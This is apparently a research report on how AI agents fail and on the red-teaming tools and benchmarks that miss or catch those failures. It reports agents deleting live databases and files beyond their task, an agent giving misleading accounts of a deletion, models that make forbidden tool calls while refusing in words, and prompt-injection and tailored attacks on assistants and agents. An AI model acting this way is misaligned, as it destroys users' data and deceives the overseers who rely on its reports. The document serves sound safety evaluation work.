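Under the technical meaning of privileges, the Replit deletion was tool misuse, but Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project behind the Agentic Top 10, uses it as the main example of a rogue agent. In this account, the agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted the database and then gave misleading answers about what it had done. AIR's rule for rogue agents also covers deceptive behaviour. This classification would not be possible under AIVSS, where OWASP treats a rogue agent as the result of other failures, such as poor access control, and not as a vulnerability in its own right.

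Wang and colleagues tested whether the cause lay in the agent's surroundings. They rebuilt the incident offline as a project with a code freeze, a bug to fix and 1,206 records of executives. The project's tests recreated a table in the live site's database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its repair would wipe the live records. In a second version, the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same. Recent models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, but in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

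This is good evidence that a shared database can cause such a loss even if the agent is doing an ordinary job. It does not establish what happened in July 2025, because the researchers did not have Replit's logs. Their rebuilt agent runs a test, whereas the agent in Sotiropoulos' account invents a task. If that account is correct, the rebuilt agent makes a different mistake with the same result.

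The classifications differ because they answer different questions. If the question is whether the agent's credentials allowed the deletion, the event is tool misuse, and the fix is to remove those credentials. If the question is whether the agent kept to its assignment, the event is a case of a rogue agent, and the fix is to watch for unexpected or misleading behaviour. If the question is what made the mistake possible, the answer is the shared database, which the developer can split in two. A company investigating such an event would benefit from asking all three questions, and a record with a single label would preserve only one of the answers.

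### What the records show about harm

AIR records realized harm in 87 of 92 failures without an attacker and in 5 of 285 disclosures and demonstrations. These shares don't measure how likely an accident or an attack is to hurt someone. Accidents usually become public because somebody suffered a loss, while researchers who demonstrate a flaw try not to cause one. In one of the five exceptions, a demonstration's code ran on the computers of 16 users who had not consented.

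A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose agents complete a million tasks and make 920 serious mistakes with no attacker involved. Of these, 87 hurt someone and become public. The other 833 do no harm, and only 5 of them become public. A registry of public failures would then contain 92 cases, 95% of them harmful. Yet only 9.5% of all the mistakes did harm, and fewer than one task in ten thousand ended in harm. In reality, the public failures can be counted from AIR, but nobody knows how many tasks agents complete or how many mistakes never become public.

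The shares also depend on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues found harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. The share rose to 31% when they removed the records from a single research website, and to 40% when they removed the ten largest sources. One productive researcher who causes no harm can therefore make agents in general look safer, though none of these figures is a corrected estimate.

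Comparisons between groups of records have the same problem. In the same 336 records, harm appears in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records about assistants are researchers' disclosures. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. The adjusted figures are also unreliable, because some of the groups behind them contain only one or two records.

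For the same reason, counting codes cannot show which of the three failures is most common. The paper warns against using the codes to estimate how common a category is or to rank risks. The registry's website, run by Enkrypt AI, suggests that users can run a simple query to check whether goal hijack accounts for most incidents in actual use, but such a query describes only the records in the registry.

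The authors work for Anaconda, a software company with a commercial interest in agent security, which benefits when agents look dangerous. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a month before the team froze the catalogue for its paper. The authors acknowledge that this conflict of interest is relevant to how they collected and labelled the records. Each record links to its source, so readers can check the records included but not what the team missed.

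The catalogue by Wang and colleagues also suggests that accidents matter. Of the 72 incidents it lists that caused harm in actual use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections, although prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. The most common causes of the 72 incidents were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. In one wrong-target incident, Claude Code used a valid command to remove the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider. Most incidents with these two causes would count as tool misuse here, so there is much more evidence of real harm from tool misuse than from the other two failures.

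Accidents account for 86% of the harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, but only 42% (34 of 81) in AIR's records in which a generative AI system acted. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues exclude agents whose owners use them maliciously, whereas AIR includes attackers who operate agents themselves. Both figures depend on public reports that may be wrong. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, they had to correct 76. Two others conflicted with their sources. In one of these, an AI agent had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

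### What a severity score can mean

A company with a long list of weaknesses has to decide which to repair first, and AIVSS is meant to help with this. It starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds points for features of the agent. The formula is

score = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

where *B* is the CVSS score, *F* the sum of ten agent factors, *T* a threat multiplier and *M* a mitigation factor. Each agent factor is 0, 0.5 or 1. Among other things, the factors describe how far the agent acts without approval, how powerful its tools are, how long it remembers and whether it works with other agents. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

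Suppose the support desk's software has a flaw with a base severity of 6.0, and somebody has demonstrated an attack on it, so *T* is 0.97. The agent scores one point each for changing live records without approval, having powerful database tools, taking instructions in ordinary language, behaving unpredictably and having long-term memory. It scores half a point each for using limited information about its surroundings, keeping incomplete logs, sometimes switching identity and working with one other agent. It cannot modify itself, so it scores zero on that factor, and the total is 7.

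The flaw's score is 4 points below the maximum, and the agent adds 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.7 points. With weak mitigation, the total is 8.7, which AIVSS rates as high. Strong mitigation multiplies the total by 0.67, lowering it to 5.8, which is medium.

The score ranks flaws roughly by priority. OWASP advises users to compare severity bands (low, medium, high and critical) and ignore small differences within a band, such as 9.4 versus 9.7. It also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The score is not a probability, and a flaw that scores 8.7 does not necessarily do one and a half times as much damage as one that scores 5.8.

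The numbers in the formula are partly conventions. OWASP calls the factor of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. Its current value has some odd effects. No vulnerability with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be rated high or critical. In the support-desk example, the final score of 5.8 is lower than the base severity of 6.0, even though OWASP describes the base severity as a floor.

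The agent factors also matter less for severe flaws. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the base severity is 9.4 and the factors sum to 9, but the formula adds only 0.5 points and the vulnerability remains critical. The factors matter most when a powerful agent has a minor software flaw. OWASP mentions a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, and recommends restricting the agent in such cases because repairing the flaw alone would reduce the risk only slightly.

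The formula does not include the kind of failure. A flaw that leads to tool misuse gets the same score as one that leads to unexpected code execution if their base severity, agent factors, threat and mitigation are the same, even though the two need different repairs. The score also requires a flaw that someone could attack. The Replit deletion did harm without an attacker, but the threat multiplier has no value for accidents. The closest option is "no known exploit", which has the lowest multiplier.

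## Why can standard AI red-teaming tools miss these failures?

A severity score can only rank weaknesses that somebody has already found. Many companies look for new ones with automated red-teaming tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak. Both are free and were first built to test what a language model writes.

### How a conventional tool works

In a conventional test, a red-teaming tool sends each prompt in a set to the target, records the response and passes it to a scorer, which marks it as a pass or a fail.

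NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* uses other names for these parts. A generator connects garak to the system under test, probes send prompts designed to make it fail, and detectors check each response for that failure. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes for problems such as leaked data, toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The original design paper, *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), defines a generator as any object that "generates text given some input". An agent fits this definition because it returns text, but the definition leaves out everything else an agent does.

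PyRIT works in much the same way. It can also run a multi-turn conversation, in which a second model reads each of the target's replies and writes a better attack. The scorer is often a language model too, and it judges, for example, whether the response was a refusal. The user receives a log and a figure, such as the percentage of prompts the target refused.

This design suits a chatbot, because the scorer receives everything that could do harm and a company can cheaply repeat the test whenever the model changes. It also depends on some assumptions that are reasonable for a chatbot but often wrong for an agent:

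- **Harm is visible in the text.** The scorer looks for a harmful answer or a missing refusal.
- **An attacker supplies the trigger.** The prompts are adversarial, so the test includes few ordinary requests.
- **Tools don't matter.** The target is a model without tools, or its tools are simulations that return prepared answers.
- **Permissions don't matter.** The test account may have different rights from the agent in actual use.
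- **The test can end with the reply.** The tool scores the response and moves on to the next prompt.

### A correct conversation and a wrong database

Suppose a customer, Ana Silva, writes to the support desk that she has moved to 14 Mill Road. The agent calls a tool to update her address, then replies that it has changed her address and that her next order will go to Mill Road. Both statements are true. However, the agent identified her only by surname, so the tool changed the address of all three customers called Silva, and the other two customers' orders will now go to Ana's house.

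A scorer that reads the conversation will find nothing wrong. The reply is polite and accurate, reveals nobody else's data and answers a request the agent had no reason to refuse. A person reading it would probably find nothing wrong either. To find the error, a tester would have to compare the customer records before and after the conversation.

A conventional test would probably miss this failure. Ana's message is not an attack, so it would not be among the test prompts. If a tester added it but used a model without tools, there would be no database to damage. If the tester also added a simulated database with only one Silva, the update would be correct.

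### Which assumptions hide which failures

Tests that include only attacks and score only text can easily miss tool misuse. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved no adversarial prompt. Tests can also miss failures when they give the agent narrower permissions than it has in real use. With a token that worked only in the staging environment, the PocketOS agent could have made the same wrong guess without deleting any live data. Likewise, if the sandbox was switched on during a test, it might have blocked GPT-5.6's deletions of users' files.

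When a tester attacks a model without tools, a command in the reply is only text. The scorer can label it dangerous but can't determine whether anything would have run it. Unexpected code execution can also happen without a prompt, such as when a settings file starts a program as a developer opens a project. In most of the sandbox escapes Pillar Security reported, the agent wrote a file that another program ran later, so a test that ended with the agent's reply could have missed the escape.

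Standard red-teaming tools can miss cascading failures mainly because their tests end when the agent replies. At Cline, a scorer that read only the agent's analysis of a GitHub issue would have missed the altered package that later reached users' computers. A tool that attacks one target at a time can test every agent in a team and still miss an error that arises when one agent relies on another's output.

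An agent's text can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "I will disable the firewall". PyRIT can capture and score that sentence, but it doesn't automatically check whether the agent called the firewall's software. The agent might not have access to that software.

### How many runs does a test need?

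Even a test with real tools and a good scorer can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, *n* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. The table also gives the chance of seeing the failure in 20 runs and in 5, the number of responses garak generates per prompt by default.

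| Failure occurs in | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance in 5 runs | Chance in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | 41% | 88% |
| 1% of runs | 299 | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

At a support desk that handles 1,000 tickets a day, a failure that occurs in 0.1% of tickets would happen about once a day. If each test run takes five minutes, 2,995 runs take more than ten days one after another. The tester can run them in parallel, but each run needs its own copy of the database. Otherwise one run's changes affect the others, and the runs are no longer independent.

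Repeating the same prompt may not help either. Suppose the agent changes the wrong address whenever two customers share a surname, and never otherwise. If 1% of customers share a surname, the failure rate across all customers is 1%. But a tester who sends the same message 299 times from a customer with a unique surname will never see the failure. Testers have to vary the situation, which is difficult if nobody has thought of shared surnames.

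The formula also assumes that the scorer detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, finding a failure that occurs in 1% of runs takes 598 runs instead of 299. If it can't detect the failure at all, as with Ana's address, no number of runs is enough.

Some failures are more common. In the rebuilt version of the Replit deletion, recent models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database. At that rate, a tester who ran five sessions and checked the records would find the failure 97% of the time.

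### The Cloud Security Alliance's evaluation of PyRIT

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worked with the OWASP AI Exchange to examine how well PyRIT handles agents. According to the Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (released 15 June 2026), the team ran PyRIT in an isolated environment and connected it to GPT-4 through OpenAI's and Microsoft's services. The tests therefore targeted chat models, which were old by 2026, rather than agents with working tools. Any roles, memories and permissions existed only as claims in the prompts.

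The team compared PyRIT's features with the Alliance's guide to red teaming agents. The table summarises the part of its assessment most relevant to agents.

| What a tester wants to do | PyRIT's support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send many prompts or hold adaptive conversations | Full | PyRIT automates the sending, scoring and logging |
| Test claims of a new role or a gradual change of goal | Supported | The tester can write these into the prompts |
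| Test false memories | Supported | The test covers only the model's responses |
| Test tool misuse | Partial | PyRIT scores statements about tools, not actual calls |
| Test behaviour over long tasks | Partial | PyRIT does not detect gradual changes by itself |
| Track the agent's internal state | None | PyRIT records only responses |
| Test coordination between agents | None | PyRIT tests one target at a time |

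The Alliance estimates that PyRIT covers more than 95% of core red-teaming work, 80% of prompt-based agent testing, and 40% of the validation of whole agent systems. These figures describe PyRIT's features, not the share of failures it finds. The assessment has no separate entry for unexpected code execution.

An appendix describes a test for tool misuse that uses 20 prompts directly asking for something forbidden, such as turning off a firewall. A language model judges whether each reply is a refusal. The appendix lists 19 refusals, one unclear reply and no compliant replies, but these numbers appear under a heading about the expected output format, so they may be an illustration rather than a measurement.

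Even as a measurement, the 20 prompts would be weak evidence. The plan's hypothesis is that a well-guarded model complies with fewer than 5% of such prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of possible attacks, zero failures in 20 is consistent with a true rate of almost 14%. The tester would need 59 prompts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

More basically, counting refusals works only for requests that the agent should refuse. The agent was right to accept Ana's request but made its mistake while carrying it out. The appendix's memory test has a similar gap. Its prompts include a false claim about what the model remembers, but the test doesn't put a false note into stored memory, so it can't show whether such a note would mislead the agent in a later session.

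The evaluation is good evidence about PyRIT's design at the time, but it does not measure how many failures PyRIT misses, since that would require testing it on agents with known faults. The Alliance still considers PyRIT valuable for repeated testing, and recommends recording the agent's actual tool calls and comparing them with what the model wrote.

### Models that refuse in words and act anyway

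Two studies from 2026 tested whether a refusal in text reliably means that the model will not act. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They collected 17,420 usable runs, most with harmful requests. Software checked the tool calls against fixed rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the final message.

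All six models sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their message. In one run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also requested patient data and an export of a document. Models made the call and then refused 219 times even when their standing instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. A scorer that read only the final message would have counted all 219 as successful refusals.

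Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message after all the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data and then withheld it. In some runs, software also blocked the forbidden call and told the model so, which may have prompted the refusal. Still, the models attempted a forbidden action in every case, and a later refusal would not undo a deletion or payment made with a real tool.

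The study also tested each model with three versions of its standing instructions. The share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points between versions, depending on the model. A test that uses different instructions from the deployed agent may therefore produce a very different score, even with the same model and tools.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote each harmful request in two versions, one as a chat message and one for a model with tools. Across five open models, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, 52%, although it refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat.

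Command R has the lowest figure partly because it seldom used tools, so the figure is not evidence that the model is careful. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1.

The second version of each request added tools and also named the ones to use, so part of the gap may come from the wording. The models are also smaller and older than the leading ones of late 2026. Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found that a signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools, so the weaker signal explains only part of the gap.

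### The same model, alone and inside an agent

In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B by itself and inside a system of six agents that analysed an online shop's sales. They began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. A second model then rewrote each request over four rounds to get past the refusal, and succeeded with 15 of them.

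The researchers inserted these 15 successful attacks at 29 points in the agents' work. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% across those points. It averaged 57% when the attack looked like a message from the user and 40% when it looked like a tool's result. Testing the model alone therefore gave some warning, but not a reliable estimate of the danger at a particular point.

Wicaksono and colleagues also retried 15 of the 23 requests that had failed against the model alone, adapting the attacks to the agents' work. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time at points that involved a tool call and 37% elsewhere. They conclude that some vulnerabilities exist only in agents.

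This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The attacks on the agents had five rounds of rewriting instead of four. They were also unstable, and when the researchers repeated successful attacks, the success rate fell by 50% to 80%. Some of the 23 requests may therefore have failed the first time by chance. Repeating them against the model alone would have shown how many. The study also covers only one model, at a low reasoning setting, in one kind of business.

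Although the study is about agents, it used a language model to rate how harmful the text was. The results show that a model writes different text when it runs inside an agent, but not whether the agents misused a tool, ran code from an unknown source or passed on an error.

### Generic prompts and tailored attacks

Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a demonstration with a financial assistant that could verify users, check balances, withdraw money and query a database. The security company first attacked the assistant with a generic library of prompts, which gave it a low risk score of 11 out of 100. All attempts to make it write harmful content failed.

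The library's prompts were not based on the withdrawal tool or the structure of the database. For the second test, software questioned the assistant about its tools, data and restrictions, and then generated attacks to fit them. The risk score rose to 71, which is rated high. In the most serious attack, a fictional film scenario led the assistant to ignore errors about account balances. The assistant changed the balances of 88 wallets and reported moving $440,000. Another attack obtained the financial records of three users.

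Palo Alto Networks confirmed the first attack in the assistant's logs, so the evidence does not depend on the assistant's account. But the company built the assistant for research, and it sells the product that ran the tailored test. It added agent-testing features to that product in February 2026 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) and published the demonstration in March. Knowledge of the tools was also not the only difference between the two tests. The wallet attack succeeded only on the fifth attempt, and the company attributes the higher score partly to persistence.

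The generic library found some real problems. The assistant revealed its standing instructions in every attempt and its tools in about half, and roughly 20% of prompt injections succeeded. A tester could have used the list of tools to plan further attacks, but a manager who read only the score of 11 would have had little reason to continue testing.

Two academic studies also support using attacks that adapt to the target. In *CART* (2026), fixed prompts found almost no failures in agent scenarios, while an adaptive method found many in every model. Gemini, Grok and GPT models were more vulnerable in these scenarios than in tests without tools. But the adaptive method spends more of its attempts on whatever has already worked. Most of the failures it found involved malicious tool registration, so the high failure rates do not mean that it found many different weaknesses.

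*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that fixed attack templates gave "weak and uneven coverage" compared with attacks refined by studying the agent's steps. Some hand-written templates happened to fit one task but failed on others. The main test used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, so the size of the difference may not be the same for stronger agents. Both studies propose the adaptive method that did better.

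### What benchmarks leave out

Developers also test agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases for comparing models. InjecAgent, from 2024, is a well-known benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It combines 62 attacks with each of 17 tools that a user might call, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the attacker's instruction is in a tool's response.

Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the failures in AIR. Their catalogue distinguishes 12 attack surfaces, meaning the kinds of system that a failure can involve. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them:

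| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants | 434 | 41.2% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41.2% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 17.6% |
| The nine others, including memory stores and multi-agent systems | 0 | 0% |

An attacker triggers all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, whereas AIR contains 92 failures that involve no attacker. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a database during a routine task.

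InjecAgent's designers set out to test prompt injection, and the audit does not show that the benchmark does this badly. Kumar and colleagues also had to decide which surface each tool resembled, and different decisions could change the count of three. The finding that all the cases involve an attacker is more certain, because it follows directly from how the benchmark works. The number of cases is also a poor guide to breadth when the cases come from combining two short lists.

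#### Do safety benchmarks agree?

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent resists indirect prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. The table gives the unsafe rates of four of the models.

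| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across all four rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so they found no evidence of agreement.

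This finding does not establish that the benchmarks disagree. Only eleven models had complete results, and ten of those scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. Scores on benchmarks for different risks can also differ because a model can be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at ignoring hidden instructions.

The AgentDojo scores are also puzzling, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for every attack on AgentDojo but none on InjecAgent, although both test prompt injection. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to very capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones, but that should have made the same models fail on InjecAgent too. Somebody should repeat the AgentDojo runs before anyone relies on the value of *W*. A company would still be unwise to choose a model by its rank on a single benchmark.

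Li and colleagues surveyed 40 benchmarks. Of these, 34 run in sandboxes and only one uses live systems, while 26 give the agent a limited set of tools. They found none that tests cascading failures between agents, though some measure whether one compromised agent can mislead others. They also found none designed mainly to test robustness, a category that includes errors that build up over many steps.

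Tools that check only the final output can miss failures that happen earlier. In AgentLeak, a benchmark that tests teams of agents with private data, an audit of the outputs alone missed 41.7% of privacy violations. Much of the data leaked in messages between agents, which a user would not normally read.

### What current versions can do

Developers of these tools can reasonably object that much of this criticism describes older versions or basic settings. NVIDIA writes that garak now works with anything from a bare model to a full application with tools. Its Agent Breaker probe attacks agents through their tools. According to its documentation, the tester can list the agent's tools or let the probe query the agent about them. A second model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes attacks that target them, adjusting the attacks after failed attempts.

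This removes the main weakness of the generic library in the Palo Alto Networks demonstration, but Agent Breaker still has limits. It is off by default, so a team that runs garak with its standard settings will not use it. It checks whether an attack succeeded by talking to the agent, not by inspecting the database. It also analyses tools one at a time, with up to five attempts each. For an agent with 12 tools, that is at most 60 attempts, none designed to cover the 144 ordered pairs of tools.

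PyRIT has changed too. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* reports that version 1.0.0 renamed core components and added techniques from garak, so older instructions may be out of date. Microsoft's *Releases* lists a target that supports tool and function calls, which qualifies the Alliance's finding that PyRIT can't observe such calls. A tester may now be able to capture the model's request for a tool, but still has to check separately what the request changed in another system.

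Commercial products have also begun to test agent systems as well as models. In November 2025, Microsoft announced this feature, then in public preview, for its AI Red Teaming Agent, which uses PyRIT (Microsoft, 2025). Testers can also extend the free tools, for example by connecting PyRIT to a simulated environment or to the agent's logs, but the Alliance warns that this takes considerable engineering work and expertise.

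Conventional tests remain useful even without these extensions. Prompt injection is a common way to attack an agent, and a company that finds this weakness early can restrict the agent before connecting it to anything valuable. In the study by Wicaksono and colleagues, attacks that worked on the model alone also worked in the agent system more than half the time when they looked like user messages. A failed chatbot test is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety because the test may not have included the conditions in which the agent fails.

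### What it means to miss a failure

A tool can miss a failure because the test never triggered it, the scorer had no access to evidence of the damage, or the tester ran too few trials. The tester can correct these problems by adding ordinary requests, connecting realistic tools with the permissions used in production, inspecting the database, or running the test more often. The tester could still use PyRIT or garak to send the prompts.

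The evidence therefore supports a claim about the scope of these tools, but it doesn't show that they are unable to find tool misuse, unexpected code execution or cascading failures. None of the studies tested PyRIT or garak on a set of agents with known faults of all three kinds and counted how many each tool found, so the share of these failures that the tools miss is unknown.

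## What kinds of testing and safeguards work better?

Testers have to check what the agent changed to find tool misuse, what code ran and where it came from to find unexpected code execution, and how far a fault spreads to find cascading failures. Software engineering already has methods for all three, and researchers have begun to adapt them to agents.

### Checking what changed

A state check compares the systems an agent can change before and after a run. Take Ana Silva's request for a new address, where the agent gave a polite and truthful reply but changed the address of every customer called Silva. A tester could catch this in four steps:

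1. Fill a test database with customers, including several called Silva, and save a copy.
2. List the changes that the request authorises, in this case one new address in Ana's record.
3. Let the agent handle Ana's message.
4. Compare the database with the saved copy and remove the authorised changes from the result.

The agent changed three addresses but was authorized to change only one, so the run fails because of the two unauthorized changes. Ordinary software compares the changes with what was authorized, so the agent's reply cannot influence the verdict.

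*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) writes the same idea as a formula:

unauthorised changes = *W* \ *A*

where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A* is the set it was allowed to make, and the backslash removes from *W* everything that is also in *A*. The formula uses the log of tool calls as well as the final state. This matters because an agent might cancel a meeting and then restore it, which leaves the calendar as it was but sends every guest two confusing notices.

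Someone has to write the list of authorised changes for every task, and people do not always agree on it. Three outsiders reviewed a sample of changes from this benchmark. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with the benchmark's verdict on 72 of them. They were divided on some others. A state check also ignores data that the agent only reads. If the list allows emails to Ana without restricting their content, the check will pass an email to Ana that contains Ben's address, so the tester has to search the text for other customers' data.

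### AgentDojo and ToolEmu

Two tests from 2024 shaped much of the later work. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured whether agents could do their work while resisting indirect prompt injection. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Across these settings there are 97 ordinary user tasks, and each setting has its own list of attackers' goals, such as sending money to a stranger. Combining every task with every goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases.

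For each AgentDojo case, one function checks the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Models at the time solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% when a second model screened for injections. More capable models were often easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task too. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

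ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, looked for accidents rather than attacks. It gave agents underspecified instructions and used GPT-4 to imitate the tools, which avoided having to build them. Li and colleagues report that it covered 311 tools and 144 test cases, and that setting up a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reported failures that the reviewers rejected. It does not measure how many failures ToolEmu missed.

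A language model that imitates a tool produces a plausible result, which may differ from what the real tool would return. The agent that deleted 48,218 files went wrong because 614 links led out of the folder it was clearing. A simulated disk would contain such links only if somebody had thought to include them. Debenedetti and colleagues add that text planted to deceive the agent could also deceive the model imitating the tool or the model scoring the run. AgentDojo avoids this problem by using ordinary code instead of models, but its bank and email accounts are small data structures filled with invented records. All of its security cases also require an attacker.

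#### The same attack in a different place

AgentDojo normally puts the attacker's text in the data that tools return. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models with identical text placed either in that data or in a tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Moving the text from the data to the description raised the attack's success rate against Gemini 3 Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%, but lowered it against GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%.

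The two tests ranked 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. Absolute risk changed less for most models. Testing returned data alone underestimated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points, though by far more for a few models.

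Li and colleagues found AgentDojo scores of 100% for several recent models, including GPT-5.4. Sakib and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 29.4 percentage points more often through descriptions than through returned data, so the success rate through returned data was at most 70.6%. The two studies may have used different attack texts, which is another reason not to treat an attack success rate as a fixed property of a model.

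### Ambiguous requests without an attacker

Several tests from 2026 cover accidents, as ToolEmu does, and check the state of the environment, as AgentDojo does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 kinds of server and software maintenance, each modelled on a documented incident or on how a tool behaves. Each request has 32 versions, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. A clear version names one item to delete, while a vague one might refer to "the old one" when several items fit. The environment and the correct action are the same in every version, so differences in results between versions come from the wording.

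Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. They were almost as willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. An agent could have passed by asking which item the user meant. But only one of the 32 versions was the fully explicit baseline, and the researchers had switched off confirmation for individual actions, so the results do not show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

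*Task Success Is Not Enough* applies its formula to 11 models on SABENCH, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Of the runs that counted as successful, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. This figure needs care because the benchmark sets no goal for ambiguous tasks and counts every run on them as successful. For clear tasks, the figure is 4.1%. When requests were ambiguous, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

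*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user didn't ask it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for.

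Chen and colleagues searched for small wording changes that would lead an agent to complete a task and also do harm, kept the cases where this happened, and selected the 150 with the highest quality scores. The 37% is therefore not an estimate of safety in everyday use. But they built the set with weaker models than the ones they tested, so the result shows that stronger models repeat many of the same mistakes. Each task checks for only one kind of harm, so an agent that did some other damage would pass.

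| Test | What the agent receives | What the test inspects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench | Maintenance requests, mostly vague | Files, command logs and services, before and after | 55.8% to 67.8% of runs in which the agent acted crossed a boundary, depending on the agent and model |
| SABENCH | Office requests, 45 of 201 ambiguous | Every successful change in the log | 15.2% of runs made an unauthorised change |
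| VeriHarm-Bench | Coding tasks chosen because they had led to harm | One specified harm per task | 58.2% of runs completed the task and did the harm |

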